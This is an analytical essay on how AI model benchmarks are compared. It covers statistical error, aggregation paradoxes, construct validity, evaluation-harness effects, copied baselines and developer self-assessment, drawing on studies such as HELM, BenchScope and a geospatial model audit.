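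Only the 100 cases on which the models disagree affect the gap, so the gap's standard error is about √100 ÷ 1,000, or one percentage point. A three-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be chance. If C and D had earned the same scores on two separate sets of 1,000 cases, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points and the evidence would have been borderline. Some of the gap might also have come from one set being easier.

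Showing that two models are equally good takes more cases than people might expect. Singh's formula for the number of questions is:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d ÷ m)²

*d* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and *m* is the largest difference at which the models still count as equal. The two constants allow at most a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equal, and give an 80% chance of declaring them equal if they are.

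In one of Singh's comparisons, GPTQ and AWQ scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 GSM8K questions. The gap was 0.58 points, but their results differed on 17.66% of the questions. With a margin of two points, the formula gives (2.487 × √0.1766 ÷ 0.02)², or about 2,730 questions, so the test was less than half as long as it needed to be. If each model had answered a different set of questions, each set would have needed about 5,900.

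If two rival developers each release their model's answer to every question, and they use the same questions and scoring, an outsider can compare the models without running either. This is the most that reporting standards can achieve on their own. It still requires both developers to have picked the same questions, and if they agree on those in advance, they have started to organise a shared test.

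An agent's failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose an agent crashes on 10 of 100 tasks and solves 80 of the other 90. Its developer could report a success rate of 89% by leaving out the crashes or 80% by counting them. Crashes, refusals and blank answers matter to anyone who relies on the agent. A good report can include them and, if the agent tried each task five times, give all five results rather than the best one, but readers still have to trust that the developer kept every run. A benchmark organiser who sets the number of attempts beforehand and keeps the log removes much of that doubt.

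Comparing models on problems newer than their training data can require retesting a model whose report is already published. If Model E's training data ends in January and Model F's in June, a problem that first appeared in March is not in E's training data but may be in F's. A fair comparison therefore needs problems from July or later. F's developer can use such problems and describe them in its report, but E's developer may have published its report in April, before they existed. Someone would then have to test E again, however good that report was. Medical data raises a similar difficulty, and Cleland and colleagues want test cases that no company has used to develop any of the products being compared.

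The order of two models can also change from one group of people to another. NIST found that IntelliVision's error rates varied with sex and region of birth, although the company had advertised "zero gender or racial bias". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) supported the case against the company but denied that equal error rates are the only reasonable meaning of "unbiased". Ferguson argued that a seller who uses the word without defining it needs evidence for every reasonable interpretation. Test organisers can avoid part of this dispute by publishing the false positive and false negative rates for each group, so that readers can apply their own definition.

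Reports could say far more about subgroups than they do. Only 31 of the 691 summaries of cleared AI devices described the participants' demographics. But a breakdown is useful only if each group is large enough. If a product detects the disease in 90% of 50 minority-group patients who have it, the standard error is about four points, which is too large to distinguish the product from most good rivals. Cleland and colleagues therefore want organisers to include enough serious cases from important subgroups while keeping the data as a whole representative of the population. Companies testing their own products could do the same, but they would also all have to define the groups and the disease in the same way.

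Whether a model beats a simple baseline is the question best suited to a developer's own report, because the developer can run both on the same cases without cooperation from rivals. The report does have to describe the baseline properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) criticises model reports that claim a score "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. Beating first-year students is a different achievement from beating specialists. A developer also has a reason to put more effort into its own model than into the baseline, which is one argument for having someone else repeat the test.

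For a health service, current practice is usually the baseline that matters. Cleland and colleagues want organisers to decide before the test what sensitivity and specificity a product needs in order to match or exceed the current standard. Otherwise, people who have seen the results could choose thresholds that their preferred product meets.

Comparing models on cost requires knowing their accuracy at several spending limits. Suppose Model G solves 80% of programming tasks at $2 each, and Model H solves 85% at $10 each. Most of H's cost may come from the last few points. If H could also solve 80% at $1 each with a shorter limit on its reasoning, it would be the cheaper model for anyone satisfied with 80%. A developer can report its own model's accuracy at several spending limits, but if G and H took different tests, their costs are not comparable, because 80% may be much harder to reach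 on one test than on the other.

Even a perfect reporting standard leaves out models that nobody has reported on. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* examined 26 regulator-approved products that analyse images of tissue samples. Only 42% had a peer-reviewed publication describing a test on outside data. The other products may be just as good, and a buyer who considered only published evidence could miss the best one.

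Test organisers can usually evaluate a language model without the developer's help if anyone can download it or pay to use it, but they often need the company's help to test a medical product, and a company that expects a poor result can decline. Cleland and colleagues would admit only companies that agree beforehand to publish their results under their own names. They acknowledge that this condition may put off some companies and bias the selection. They would publish the list of companies invited and how each responded, so that readers could see which were missing. They would also repeat the test as new products and versions appear, so that a company with a late entry could still take part.

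## The case that no benchmark can name a best model

Suppose every eligible model takes a common test under the same conditions, and the organisers publish every score. Sceptics think the ranking would still depend on the test's tasks, how it scores each task and how it adds up the scores. Other organisers could make equally sensible choices and get a different winner.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks and conclude that no benchmark is neutral, because whoever builds one has to decide what is worth measuring. They looked only for critical studies, so their review is a good guide to critics' objections but not to how often benchmarks go wrong. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), on comparing algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, states the sceptical view most bluntly: there is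 "no right way to choose and therefore no one best algorithm".

### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose two models, A and B (not the pair from the earlier example), take the same three tests.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 2 |
| Model B | 78 | 78 | 69 | 75 | 1 |

B has the higher average, but A scores higher on two of the three tasks. A also has the higher median, 80 to 78. Better reporting can't settle which model is best, because readers already have all the scores.

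The average gives each task a weight of one third. If Task 3 instead has weight *w*, and the other two tasks share the rest equally, A's lead is:

2 × (1 − w) − 19 × w = 2 − 21w

A comes first if *w* is below 2/21, or about 9.5%. A is therefore the better choice for someone who rarely needs Task 3, and B is better for most other people. The organisers may have decided the winner by including Task 3, since A would lead on the first two tasks alone.

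### Tasks as voters

This problem is much older than AI, because elections also have to combine many rankings into one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. They call a benchmark *cardinal* if it averages scores and *ordinal* if it uses only each task's ranking of the models. A cardinal benchmark would rank B first, and an ordinal one would rank A first.

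Counting wins ignores that A won its two tasks by only two points each. It also lets irrelevant models affect the result. Suppose Model C enters with scores of 70, 70 and 60, and Model D with 65, 65 and 55. Both are worse than B on every task. HELM has ranked models by how often they beat other models, and by that rule A now wins six of its nine comparisons while B wins seven. Although nobody retested A or B, B has overtaken A because C and D both beat A on Task 3.

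In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found real cases of this in HELM's results on MMLU. They ranked 15 models on world history questions by accuracy, speed and answer length, and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. Adding a model could cause such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects.

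In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every defect of this kind. In Zhang and Hardt's version, for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models, an ordinal method cannot meet all of these conditions:

- No single task dictates the overall order.
- If every task puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
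- The method gives an overall ranking whatever rankings the tasks produce.

Counting wins breaks the condition about pairs of models. A majority vote on each pair satisfies it, but can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found this example in HELM's results on formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
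| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found a circle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they were searching for one. When they took many groups of models and ranked them on one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, majority voting gave a consistent order 81% of the time. With three measures of accuracy, it almost always did. Arrow's theorem shows that every method fails for some possible set of rankings, but real models may rarely produce such rankings, especially when the measures are all about the same thing.

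The theorem does not apply to averaging, because averaging uses the size of the gaps. But averaging treats a point on any task as worth the same. B's higher average comes entirely from its 19-point lead on Task 3. Suppose the organisers replaced 80% of that task's answer key with random answers. The task would still tend to put B ahead, but the expected gap would shrink to 3.8 points. That is less than A's combined lead of four points on the other tasks, so A would have the higher average.

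Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of this kind that would disrupt real leaderboards most. While leaving at least half of every answer key intact, they could reverse the order of 13% of the pairs among the top 100 models on the OpenLLM leaderboard. This is a worst case that nobody would create on purpose, but tasks do differ in how widely they spread models' scores. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the easier a leaderboard was to disrupt. Organisers can get a stable ranking by choosing tasks that rank models similarly, but the extra tasks then add little information beyond what one task provides.

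### How often the winner changes

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that a method can look superior because researchers happened to adopt tasks that suit it. They recalculated the ranking of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, for different selections of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. On the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they listed.

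Those models are long out of date, but a later analysis of a much larger leaderboard found the same problem. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) used the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It weighted the benchmarks at random 10,000 times. The winner differed from the official one 38% of the time, and 23 different models came first at least once. With weights close to equal, the winner still changed 12% of the time. The official leader ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

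An equally weighted average can still give one ability extra weight. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted much the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, though, so the leaderboard identified a group of strong models much more reliably than a single best one.

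*Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards covering language, images, speech, video, tabular data and forecasting. It compared every pair of leading models, usually the top 20, and applied three tests to the model with the better average in each pair. The last column below shows the results of these tests for B's lead over A.

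| Test | What it measures | Pass mark | B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | The average gap, divided by the standard deviation of the gap across tasks | Above 0.2 | 5 ÷ 12.1 = 0.41, pass |
| Win rate | The share of tasks that the leader wins | Above 60% | 33%, fail |
| Breakdown point | The smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost the leader its lead | Above 20% | 33%, pass |

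B passes the breakdown test only because it has just three tasks. Removing one task reverses the order, but that task is a third of the benchmark. No benchmark with fewer than five tasks can fail this test, so the test isn't much use for small benchmarks.

The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on HELM's version of MMLU to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. The 75% came from scoring the forecasts by squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Absolute error gave 62% for the same models and data, so the choice of metric alone can make a ranking more fragile.

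Oh's pass marks are lenient, but a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of the three tests, which makes the overall rates look worse. On the two language model leaderboards, most pairs passed all three tests. Fragility on HELM's MMLU was worst among the top ten models, where people care most about the exact order. Using 57 subjects instead of 7 made little difference. Oh recommends that researchers write "ranks first on this benchmark" rather than "state-of-the-art" when the evidence is narrow.

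Some rankings depend much less on the organisers' choices. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial software tools, kept the same top three when the researchers dropped any one of its nine measures or used medians instead of averages. *OpenMHC* (2026), which tests models on data from wearable devices, kept the same winner and top three under several ways of combining scores. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared each pair of entries again on only the tasks that both could solve alone, and the higher-ranked entry won 294 times out of 300. Sceptics are right that any ranking could depend on the organisers' choices, but the organisers can check whether a particular one does.

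### Whether a test measures what its name says

A model can also be the clear and stable winner on a benchmark that tests something other than its stated target. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Reasoning, for example, is a construct, which means that nobody can measure it directly and researchers have to choose tasks that stand in for it.

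In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. They use GSM8K to show the steps between a construct and a score. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. A model could lose marks for its formatting or gain them by remembering the answers, neither of which has much to do with reasoning.

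A benchmark can also cover too little of its subject. Some math benchmarks use questions from AIME, a competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, but a buyer would have to take its validity on trust.

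Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than tests of different abilities do. The benchmarks often didn't meet this standard, and those for bias or for refusing harmful requests frequently disagreed with others of the same kind. Desai and colleagues point out that such concepts may have several parts, so two valid tests of the same concept could still disagree.

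BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, is a more worrying case. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may be bad at reasoning. Accuracy scores on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers of commercial models often report no other test of bias, so a buyer who wants the least biased model could end up choosing the one that reasons best.

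How answers were scored also mattered. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

One of these findings helps the defenders of benchmarks. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked the models so similarly that Desai and colleagues could not tell the two abilities apart. This casts doubt on the separate labels, but it also means that an organiser would often get much the same ranking from either kind of test.

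### What a common test can still establish

Defenders of a separate benchmark can give up the idea of a best model and still have a good case. Separate reports usually can't establish even the narrow claim that a model is best on a given set of cases by a given measure. The sceptics' evidence also relies on common tests. Sha and Zhao could try thousands of weightings only because all the models had been tested on the same six benchmarks.

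Sometimes one model leads on every task. It then has the highest average under any positive weights and wins the most tasks, so the method of combining scores does not change which model ranks first.

When the models have different strengths, a buyer with a defined use can choose the tasks and weights. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a way to rank models by the preferences of the people who will use them, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses benchmarks that let each user request a comparison with particular weights. Suppose a law firm would use a model for summaries (Task 1) 45% of the time, translation (Task 2) 45% of the time and drafting contracts (Task 3) 10% of the time. Its weighted averages are:

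- Model A: 0.45 × 80 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.10 × 50 = 77.0
- Model B: 0.45 × 78 + 0.45 × 78 + 0.10 × 69 = 77.1

The models are practically tied for this firm, so it could reasonably choose the cheaper one. But weighting by time assumes that mistakes are equally serious on every task, and a bad contract may do far more harm than a clumsy summary. The firm could give contracts more weight, or require a score of at least 60 on them, which would rule out A. It should decide this before seeing the results, as Cleland and colleagues recommend for medical screening.

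Buyers who can't agree on weights may still be able to shorten the list of models. Gordienko and colleagues suggest comparing the models in pairs and choosing the one that beats all the others. If there isn't one, buyers take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and pick from that group according to their own priorities. Gordienko and colleagues tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results. Forty gave a consistent ranking, and another 21 had one model that beat all the rest. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set.

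This reply works well for a buyer who knows what the model is for, as long as the tests resemble the work. Careful weighting cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Oh gives the example of someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score and gets a model that is weak at chemistry. That buyer should have looked at the model's score on the chemistry questions, and ideally at some real tutoring.

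The reply is much weaker for a public leaderboard, whose readers want models for many different purposes. No single set of weights suits them all, so unless one model leads on nearly everything, the sceptics are right that the leaderboard can't show them which is best, though it can still be useful to them. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the voting analysis, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), but thinks they can be fixed. A leaderboard that published the scores for each task and let readers set their own weights would answer much of the sceptics' complaint.

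## Does full disclosure make separately obtained scores comparable?

Readers who want to weight a leaderboard's tasks for themselves need scores that are comparable in the first place. When two scores come from separate tests, the gap between them has three parts, even if both groups disclosed their conditions completely:

reported gap = gap on a common test + effect of each group's own conditions + chance

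The middle part is the points one model gained from being tested under its own group's conditions instead of the common ones, minus the points the other model gained from its group's conditions. Readers can learn what the conditions were from disclosure, but not how much they changed each model's score. A shared evaluation tests both models under the common conditions, so the middle part is zero and nobody has to estimate it.

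### How many points is a known difference worth?

Tau2-Bench is a benchmark for customer service agents in which another language model plays the customer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on it with three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the customer, keeping the tasks, tools and scoring the same. The table gives the retail results for two of those versions.

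| | Sonnet 4 as customer | Sonnet 5 as customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air (an early version) | 69.1% | 86.6% | +17.5 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 68.4% | 75.7% | +7.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.2% | 86.4% | +18.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0% | 80.7% | +23.7 |

Suppose GLM's developer had reported 80.7% with Sonnet 5 as the customer, INTELLECT-3's developer had reported 68.4% with Sonnet 4, and both had named the customer model. GLM would appear to lead by 12.3 points. With Sonnet 4 as the customer for both, GLM trails by 11.4 points, because its score is 23.7 points lower than with Sonnet 5. With Sonnet 5 for both, GLM leads by 5.0 points, because INTELLECT-3's score is 7.3 points higher than with Sonnet 4.

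The winner still depends on which customer the organisers choose, as the sceptics can point out, but each common test shows which model does better with the chosen customer. The 12.3-point gap doesn't show this for either customer.

A reader could try to correct the gap using other models. Rufus-Air and Nemotron each gained about 18 points from the change of customer. Subtracting 18 from GLM's score gives 62.7%, which puts INTELLECT-3 ahead by 5.7 points. INTELLECT-3 does lead with Sonnet 4, but by twice that margin. The correction also requires someone to have run the other two models with both customers, and it doesn't carry over to other tasks. On telecom tasks, the same change raised Rufus-Air's score by 11 points and GLM's by only 0.9.

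The Rufus-Air paper also shows how little a well-documented table of separate results can establish. Chang and colleagues ran four of the ten models in their main table and copied the other six models' scores, giving a source for each number. They warn that the table is "not a comparison under a common setup". Rufus-Air's final version scored 85.3% on the retail tasks, against a copied 62.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Qwen3.5 score came from an NVIDIA report that didn't name the customer model. Changing the customer model alone moved GLM's score by 23.7 points, so a similar difference could account for Rufus-Air's whole 22.7-point lead. If NVIDIA had named the model, readers would know whether the two scores used different customer models, but they still wouldn't know what Qwen3.5 would score with Sonnet 5 as the customer.

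If one party publishes a model's scores before and after changing a single setting, the comparability signal of Reuel and colleagues can show roughly how much that setting mattered. But the party had to run the model twice to produce that information.

### When "hard" means two different things

With scores reweighted to an equal mix of easy and hard cases, Model A gets 86% and Model B gets 89.5%, assuming the two sets of hard cases were equally hard. But if A's hard cases were harder, and B would get only 70% of comparable cases right rather than 82%, B's equal-mix score falls to 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 70 = 83.5%, which puts A ahead again.

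If this equal mix is the common test, and chance played no part, A's original four-point lead breaks down as follows.

| Part of A's reported lead | Points | Can a reader calculate it from the two reports? |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead on the common test | +2.5 | No |
| A's test set had fewer hard cases than the common test | +6.0 | Yes |
| B's test set had more hard cases than the common test | +1.5 | Yes |
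| B's hard cases were easier than A's | −6.0 | No |
| Total | +4.0 | |

A reader who wants to know only which model is ahead doesn't need the exact figure of 70%. B leads on the equal mix if it gets more than 75% of A's hard cases right. A good description of both sets might let an expert judge whether B's score would stay above 75%. Sorting the individual cases by one rule would be more reliable. But if B's test set contains few cases as hard as A's, B must be tested on more of them to find out.

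### Chance error on separate and shared cases

Readers can estimate chance error quite well from a good report. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for the standard error of the gap between two models tested on separate questions. It is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. If two models score 90% and 88% on separate sets of 500 cases, the standard errors are about 1.3 and 1.5 points, and the standard error of the gap is about 2.0. The two-point lead is about the same size as its standard error, so it is very weak evidence that the first model is better.

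Now suppose both models take the same 500 cases, and on 6% of them one model is right and the other wrong. That is 30 cases. To lead by two points, the better model must win 20 of them and lose 10. The standard error of the gap is then:

√((0.06 − 0.02²) ÷ 500) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

With separate sets, each model would need about 1,640 cases for the same precision. Even with shared cases, the evidence is inconclusive, because two equally good models would split 30 disagreements at least this unevenly about 10% of the time.

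How much sharing helps depends on how often the models disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as that of a single model's score. For a model that scores 90% on 500 cases, that would make the standard error of the gap about 1.3 points. The figure of 1.1 therefore applies to two models that are somewhat more alike than usual.

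Some chance error remains because a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Averaging over repeated tries reduces this error. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant by the usual test if each model answers a separate set of questions once. The required gap falls to about 8 points if both models answer the same questions, and to 2 to 4 points if their scores are also averaged over repeated tries.

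Both calculations treat the cases as independent. If a benchmark has several questions about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Testing models on the same questions reduces only the chance error. If two developers publish every answer but use different prompts or tools, a precise estimate of the gap between their models' scores will still include the effect of those differences.

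### Scores that should match but don't

Two groups can also disclose matching settings and still produce scores that aren't comparable. Open-RS is a family of small models made by further training a DeepSeek model to improve its mathematics. Its developers reported gains of 10–15% over the original. Both groups had disclosed the same temperature and answer-length limit, but DeepSeek had not named its harness.

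Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reran the three Open-RS models and the DeepSeek model they started from under one set-up, and found no statistically significant gain. On the 2024 AIME competition, the DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% and the Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The competition has only 30 questions, and scores on such small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs, so some of the reported gains could have been luck. But the improvement claimed for DeepScaleR, which started from the same DeepSeek model, held up in the rerun, where it averaged 37.0% on AIME and did better across several tests.

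Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME score varied by up to eight points. Some of that may be chance too, but knowing which graphics card a developer used doesn't let a reader convert the score to another card. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that scores changed significantly with the version of the dataset, the order of the answer options and the way the software split a model across processors. It recommends that developers disclose all these settings, which would at least warn readers about them.

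Even publishing the code, the fullest form of disclosure, may not make a result reproducible. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* moved many benchmarks into a common harness and routinely found reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests, and leaderboard entries produced with software that differed from the public release. It therefore checks each converted benchmark by running the same agent and model on the old and new versions, and accepts the conversion only if the average scores agree within the margin of error.

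The most detailed audit of conflicting scores covers geospatial foundation models. These models learn general features from satellite images, and other groups adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that readers cannot tell from them which model is best.

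One reason is that the papers rarely use the same tests. They reported results on 401 benchmarks, and 35% of the papers with usable data included none of the ten most popular. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

Corley and colleagues then looked for cases in which papers should agree. Among 11,488 results, they found 252 combinations of model, benchmark, measure and type of test that at least two papers had reported. They calculated the difference between the highest and lowest scores for each combination.

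| Spread between papers | Combinations, out of 252 |
|---|---|
| At least 5 points | 47 |
| At least 10 points | 18 |
| At least 20 points | 6 |

The median spread was 0.1 points, so most papers agreed closely. But repeating a test with different random numbers typically changes a score by about one point, far too little to explain the 47 larger spreads.

One of the largest differences involved CROMA, a model that combines radar and optical images. On a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in the paper that introduced a model called SatDiFuser. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas on a scale from 0 to 100. Two other models also scored much higher in the SatDiFuser paper than elsewhere.

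| | Lowest published score | Score in the SatDiFuser paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 | 62.2 | 32.1 |
| DOFA | 27.7 | 53.9 | 26.2 |
| Satlas | 25.1 | 49.1 | 24.0 |

Something in the SatDiFuser set-up probably raised all three scores. It may have been the decoder, which turns a model's features into a map. The papers describe their decoders too vaguely to compare. The models rank in the same order in both columns, with CROMA above Satlas. But a reader who took Satlas's score from the SatDiFuser paper and CROMA's from the other would put Satlas 19 points ahead.

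Defenders of better reporting can reasonably cite much of this evidence. For most of the ten largest spreads, Corley and colleagues point to details that the papers left out. The audit therefore shows that the usual labels aren't enough, but not that fully documented scores would still disagree. In one case, two papers did disclose that their satellite images were cut into pieces of different sizes. The same model detected 22.5% of changes on the ground in one paper and 52.4% in the other, and Corley and colleagues could not see why the size of the pieces would matter that much.

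The audit may have put some results in the wrong group. Language models extracted the data, and five people checked a sample of 37 papers. Most of the checkers accepted 30 of 35 sampled results, and their objections were mainly about the type of test rather than the score. Some of the 47 large spreads may therefore come from tests that were not meant to be comparable.

Corley and colleagues want the field to build a shared third-party harness. Existing collections such as GEO-Bench supply data and sample code, but researchers still write much of the testing software themselves and choose how fast the added layers learn, how to crop the images and how to average the scores. "Curating more datasets does not close that protocol gap," Corley and colleagues write. Their harness would have fixed, numbered versions of each task, and any reviewer could use it to rerun a reported score. Developers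 would still run their own models on it, so the testing would not necessarily be independent.

Papers were no more likely to concentrate on common benchmarks in 2025 than in 2023, although some surveys of the field seem to assume that comparisons will improve as it matures. The problem also doesn't seem to come from careless papers, since 21 of 106 spreads in major journals and conferences were at least five points, about the same proportion as overall.

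A more serious objection is that satellite data is too varied for one test. Corley and colleagues reply that CROMA's scores differed within a single benchmark, and propose a small common core with extra tests for different sensors and tasks. This answers the objection for models that use the same kind of image. A radar-only model still can't be tested on optical images, so no harness will rank it directly against an optical-only model. Corley and colleagues also accept that developers may tune their models to a fixed core, and that licences or security rules can prevent them from releasing a model.

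### Copied and rerun baselines

The median spread of 0.1 points is suspiciously small. If two groups each test a model and their scores typically vary by about a point, they should agree to within 0.1 points less than one time in ten. In the audit, about half the combinations agreed that closely. Some types of test involve almost no randomness, so real reruns could match more often than that. But much of the agreement is more likely due to authors copying scores from earlier papers. Corley and colleagues themselves warn that the same score in several papers doesn't show that each group ran the test.

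Researchers have found clear cases of copied results in other fields. SMOTE is a method that creates artificial examples of a rare category so that software can learn to recognise it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) compared papers that used it as a baseline. In two papers by the same group, a column of results was identical to two decimal places on all 20 datasets. The review found the same pattern in papers by different groups, including one with no statement that the numbers were copied.

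A copied score adds no evidence, however many papers print it, and it makes published results look more consistent than they are. For example, if half of the 252 combinations in the satellite audit contained only copied scores, the 47 large disagreements would be 37% of the remaining combinations, compared with 19% of all 252.

Copying baseline scores can still be sensible, because it saves money and the original developers probably worked harder to get a good result from their model than a rival would. Corley and colleagues ask authors to mark every baseline as either copied, with its source and protocol, or rerun, with the new settings.

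Rerunning a baseline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected results from 885 papers on software that learns from networks, such as molecules or links between web pages. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper.

That figure probably overstates the problem. It compares each result with the best earlier one, which may have been lucky, and a paper with many results has many chances to fall short. Ritzert also warns that the collection may combine results from incompatible tests. But the shortfalls were often large. In 38.5% of the cases, replacing the paper's score with the best published one would have closed at least half of the method's gap to the leader.

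*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two similar findings. Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved language models' reasoning. The papers had given the original models lower scores than earlier reports had, and the gains did not hold up. McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of 76 papers claiming machine learning solved certain equations faster than standard methods had understated how well the standard methods performed. A shared protocol therefore needs to allow each model a comparable amount of tuning. Hochlehnert and colleagues chose the best settings for each model separately and then kept them fixed across tests.

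Language model developers often rely on copied scores. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) randomly sampled 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download.

| How the developers tested their models | Reports, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Reran all the rival models under one set-up | 8 |
| Copied some or all of the rivals' scores | 22 |
| Included a test by a third party | 8 |

Only the report on Mistral 7B both reran every rival and included a third-party test. Four of the eight reports that reran every rival were from 2025, which might be a sign of improvement, but there are too few reports to tell.

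Two language models read the reports, and a third decided the cases where their answers differed. The first two agreed on 82% to 93% of the reports, depending on the question, and nobody has checked the results by hand. The counts could be off by a few, but copying would still be much more common than a complete rerun. The sample also left out models without a linked paper, whose documentation is probably worse.

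Türkoğlu notes that developers sometimes have to copy a rival model's score because they cannot run the model themselves, and asks them to say which scores they copied. Readers would then know which comparisons to distrust, but they still would not have the scores that the rival models would have earned under the new conditions.

### What a reader can repair without a rerun

A reader with full records can usually redo any step that came after the model answered, but changing anything that influenced the answers requires running the model again.

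| Difference between two reports | What a reader can do with full records | Is a new run necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule, or how the software extracts answers | Score the saved answers again | No |
| Mix of easy and hard cases | Reweight the results | Only if too few of the cases are comparable |
| Number of attempts | Recount the saved attempts | Only if one group made too few |
| Chance error | Calculate the standard error | Only to reduce it |
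| Different questions | Make a rough estimate by statistical linking | Yes, for a close comparison |
| Prompt, tools or simulated customer | Identify the difference | Yes |
| Hardware or software that runs the model | Identify the difference | Yes |

Some of the differences that can be corrected are very large, such as the 33-point jump that Singh got by changing how the software extracted answers. Anyone with the saved answers could easily make that correction. A much smaller difference in the prompt might be impossible to correct from the records, even if both developers had published their full prompts.

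Good disclosure also reduces the work needed for a new comparison. If A's developer publishes its cases, settings and software, B's developer can test B under the same conditions without running A again, unless there is reason to doubt A's score or the hardware matters. But someone still has to run B, and outsiders may not be able to. In the satellite audit, 39% of the papers came with no downloadable model.

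## Does it matter who runs the test?

When outsiders can't run a model, the only results come from its developer. Those results may be better than an outsider would get, even if the developer reports every test honestly. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) describes this problem in computational biology. Journals and reviewers expect researchers who publish a new method to compare it with existing ones, which makes them "judge, jury and executioner" of their own work.

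Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers whose authors had tested their own methods. The authors' method usually performed best, and no paper presented its method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two measures. When authors used more than two, most of their methods did not come first on every measure.

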